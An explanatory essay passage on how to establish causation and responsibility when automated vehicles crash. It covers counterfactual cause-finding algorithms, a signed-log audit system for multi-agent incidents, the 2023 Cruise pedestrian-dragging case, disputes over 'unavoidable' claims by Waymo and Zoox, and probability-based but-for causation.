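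This approach needs extending before it can compare two cars. Its obstacles don't move or make decisions. It also excludes obstacles the car never sensed, on the grounds that they could not have affected its steering, but B could physically block A even if A's sensors missed it. Finally, its explanations consist of obstacles *sufficient* for the crash. Elimelech and colleagues leave to future work the identification of obstacles whose removal would have prevented the crash, which are closer to but-for causes.

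### Listing every cause

At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, a tool that returns a single cause could name A and omit B, whose holding was just as much a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, November 2026) gives an algorithm that provably finds every cause under Halpern's 2015 definition and returns no false ones.

The algorithm works backwards from the outcome that did not happen, which is $H = 0$ in the street scene. Under the equations, three combinations of moves lead to it: (brake, yield), (brake, hold) and (swerve, yield). When the actual moves are (swerve, hold), the algorithm in effect checks for a combination that keeps B's move. Since (brake, hold) does, A's swerve is a cause. B's holding is also a cause, because (swerve, yield) keeps A's move. If the brakes have failed and A kept on, only (swerve, yield) can lead to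 $H = 0$. It changes both cars' moves, so the pair of actual moves is the only cause.

A model with three variables can be analyzed by hand. The algorithm becomes useful when a model also includes sensors, predictions and several moments of choice. In tests on randomly generated true-or-false models, however, Woydt and colleagues found it practical only for up to 15 variables. Its results also depend on the model's equations being correct. If the equations wrongly imply that yielding would have opened the gap in time, the algorithm will always list B's holding as a cause.

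### Records held by an interested party

Each operator normally holds its own car's log, and each may have a lot of money at stake. *AUDITA*, from August 2026, treats this as part of the problem of finding the cause. In its system, every agent signs its messages cryptographically and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the messages in a shared record, so later changes are detectable.

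Before the system grades anyone's responsibility, a "gate" removes commands whose effects never reached the outcome. Afterwards, the system reruns the events without each supposed cause to confirm that the risk of harm falls. In the (keep on, hold) case with failed brakes, the gate would probably remove B's hold command, because A never tried to use the space that B occupied. Removing it would settle a question on which the definitions of causation disagree.

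In simulated incidents, forged entries had no effect on verdicts based on the signed record. With an unsigned copy, the same forgeries raised the error from 0 to 0.365 and made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 trials. Deleting entries widened the range the system reported for each agent's responsibility but did not produce a wrong figure, and the system identified whose entries were missing. In 300 accidents with no culprit, *AUDITA* named nobody, while language models used as judges always blamed someone.

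Much of the benefit comes from the reruns. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of *AUDITA* identified the right agent 41 per cent of the time, no better than the language models, which scored between 41 and 51 per cent.

*AUDITA*'s protection is also weaker for two rival cars than for machines that exchange commands, because it can miss influence that bypasses the recorded channel. A and B may send each other no messages and still affect each other through their positions on the road. When the researchers deliberately moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the recorded channel, *AUDITA* failed to detect 0.157 of the responsibility, although it assigned none of that share to an innocent agent. All these tests used simulations, and *AUDITA* has not yet been demonstrated on physical robots.

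### The San Francisco collision

A real collision shows how much the answer depends on which harm one asks about. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with officials, with a partly redacted analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent.

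The woman had entered the crossing against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. After the Nissan hit her, she landed in front of the taxi about 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi's system began to brake and steer only 0.25 seconds before impact. The taxi hit her at about 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Then it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

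| Harm | If the Nissan had not hit her | If the taxi had acted differently |
|---|---|---|
| the Nissan's impact | no harm | same harm |
| the taxi's impact | no harm | perhaps still an impact, but a slower one |
| the dragging | no harm | no harm |

The Nissan driver's conduct is a but-for cause of all three harms, including the dragging, because otherwise the woman would not have been in front of the taxi. The taxi played no part in the Nissan's impact and was clearly a but-for cause of the dragging. Whether its conduct was also a but-for cause of its own impact with her is harder to determine.

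Exponent concluded that the taxi's collision with the woman "may not have been avoidable", even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her. It also listed the system's failure to anticipate that she might enter the taxi's lane as a contributing factor. Both findings can be true if they refer to different moments. When the Nissan hit her, it may have been too late for the taxi to stop, but a system that had predicted the danger could have slowed the taxi earlier.

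A rough calculation suggests that the taxi could almost have stopped in time. At 18.4 mph, its speed when she landed, it would have covered 6.4 metres in 0.78 seconds. With the brakes assumed for A, which have a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², it would have needed 6.5 metres to stop. On these assumptions it would still have hit her, but at about 2 mph, and slightly stronger brakes would have stopped it in time. So even if the taxi could not have avoided hitting her, it might have been able to avoid seriously injuring her.

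The dragging had at least two causes inside the taxi's system. First, the system wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over. For a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. Second, the taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the system did not treat this as a valid stopping position because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

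Exponent called the first error the root cause and the second a contributing factor. By its description, however, correcting either error would apparently have kept the taxi still, so each was a but-for cause, like the two cars' moves at (swerve, hold) with working brakes. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the taxi would have stayed still with updated collision-detection software. Cruise also estimated that the problem could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles.

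The taxi's records were essential, but its log entry for a side collision was misleading. The entry recorded the system's classification of the crash, which is poor evidence of what happened. The left-hand camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the system's sensors briefly detected them. An investigator with only the system's final classifications would have missed this.

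The company's choice of footage also mattered. Early news reports blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise corrected this by showing reporters a clip that ended just before the taxi hit the woman. The clip was good evidence about the Nissan's impact but didn't show the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were so intent on correcting the early reports that they omitted other important facts.

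Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening. Exponent relied on Cruise's documents, employees and software for displaying the data. Stanford CIS (2024) cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the stopping-distance calculation behind "may not have been avoidable", the finding that most needs checking.

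### "Unavoidable" for which driver?

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The comparison therefore counts against the taxi for dragging her, but not for hitting her.

The choice of reference driver is in dispute. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing a minor injury. Waymo said that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Six days earlier, a Zoox taxi had struck a car door that someone opened in front of it, and Zoox called the contact "unavoidable". In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that both companies start the comparison too late.

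Waymo's reference driver, called NIEON, is unimpaired and always watching the source of danger. According to Koopman, the model measures how well a driver responds once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down because it was drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars around. Koopman would compare the taxi with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to such risks in advance. The US road-safety regulator has likewise asked whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution".

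In a hypothetical case, a child appears 10 metres ahead and every vehicle brakes at 7 m/s². Automated systems are assumed to respond in 0.2 seconds and humans in 1.5. According to Exponent, most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within 1.5 seconds.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| automated | 50 km/h | hits the child at 34 km/h |
| human who has not slowed | 50 km/h | hits the child at 50 km/h |
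| human who has slowed | 30 km/h | hits the child at 30 km/h |
| automated, having slowed | 30 km/h | stops after 6.6 metres |

If the automated car was travelling at 50 km/h, its maker can truthfully say that it did better than an attentive human at the same speed, and that the collision was unavoidable once the child appeared. But it did worse than a human who had slowed down, and the last row shows that the same car could have avoided hitting the child.

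The last row is the relevant one for causation because it changes only what this car did. The rows about humans put a different driver in the car's place, so they help decide how well the car should have driven. In the case of A and B, a reference driver in B's place might have noticed the pedestrian in A's lane and dropped back before A did anything, which would be some evidence that B drove badly.

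### When the replay gives only a chance

Often a different action would have saved the pedestrian in only some of the replays. Civil courts usually require that causation be more likely than not, meaning a probability above one half. This standard can produce an odd result when two cars are involved.

Suppose that A failed to brake and B failed to yield. Braking by A would have saved the pedestrian with probability 0.4, and so would yielding by B. These chances are independent, and the pedestrian would have been safe if either action had worked. Taken separately, neither failure passes the standard, because each car's operator can say that the pedestrian would probably have been hit anyway. But if both cars had acted, the probability of safety would have been

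$$1 - (1 - 0.4)(1 - 0.4) = 1 - 0.36 = 0.64.$$

The pedestrian would probably have been unhurt if both cars had done what they should, but the pedestrian cannot prove that either car's failure was a but-for cause. There is a 0.48 chance that exactly one of the two actions would have worked and a 0.16 chance that each would have worked alone, and the evidence does not establish which possibility is true. This differs from overdetermination, where it is certain that neither car could have prevented the injury alone.

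A court could avoid this result by considering the two failures together, as the HP definition does when it treats a pair of moves as one cause. The 0.64 chance of prevention would then pass the test, but each operator would answer for a harm that its own car probably could not have prevented. Alternatively, a court could award damages in proportion to the chance of avoiding the collision that each car failed to give the pedestrian. If each operator pays 40 per cent, the pedestrian receives 80 per cent of the loss, although careful driving by both cars would have had only a 64 per cent chance of preventing it. The Shapley value avoids this excess by assigning 0.32 to each car.

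The 0.64 also assumes that the two actions succeed independently, which is doubtful when the same unknown fact affects both. Suppose the main uncertainty is how far ahead the pedestrian was. A greater distance would give A more room to brake and B more time to open a gap, so the two actions would tend to succeed in the same replays. If they succeed in exactly the same 40 per cent, the probability that the collision would have been prevented had both vehicles acted is still only 0.4, which is below one half. That probability rises to 0.8 if the two actions never succeed in the same replay.

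Two experts who each studied one car could therefore agree on both figures of 0.4 and still not know whether the cars together would probably have saved the pedestrian. To find out, someone has to vary the uncertain facts for both cars in the same set of replays, which requires both operators' logs and software.
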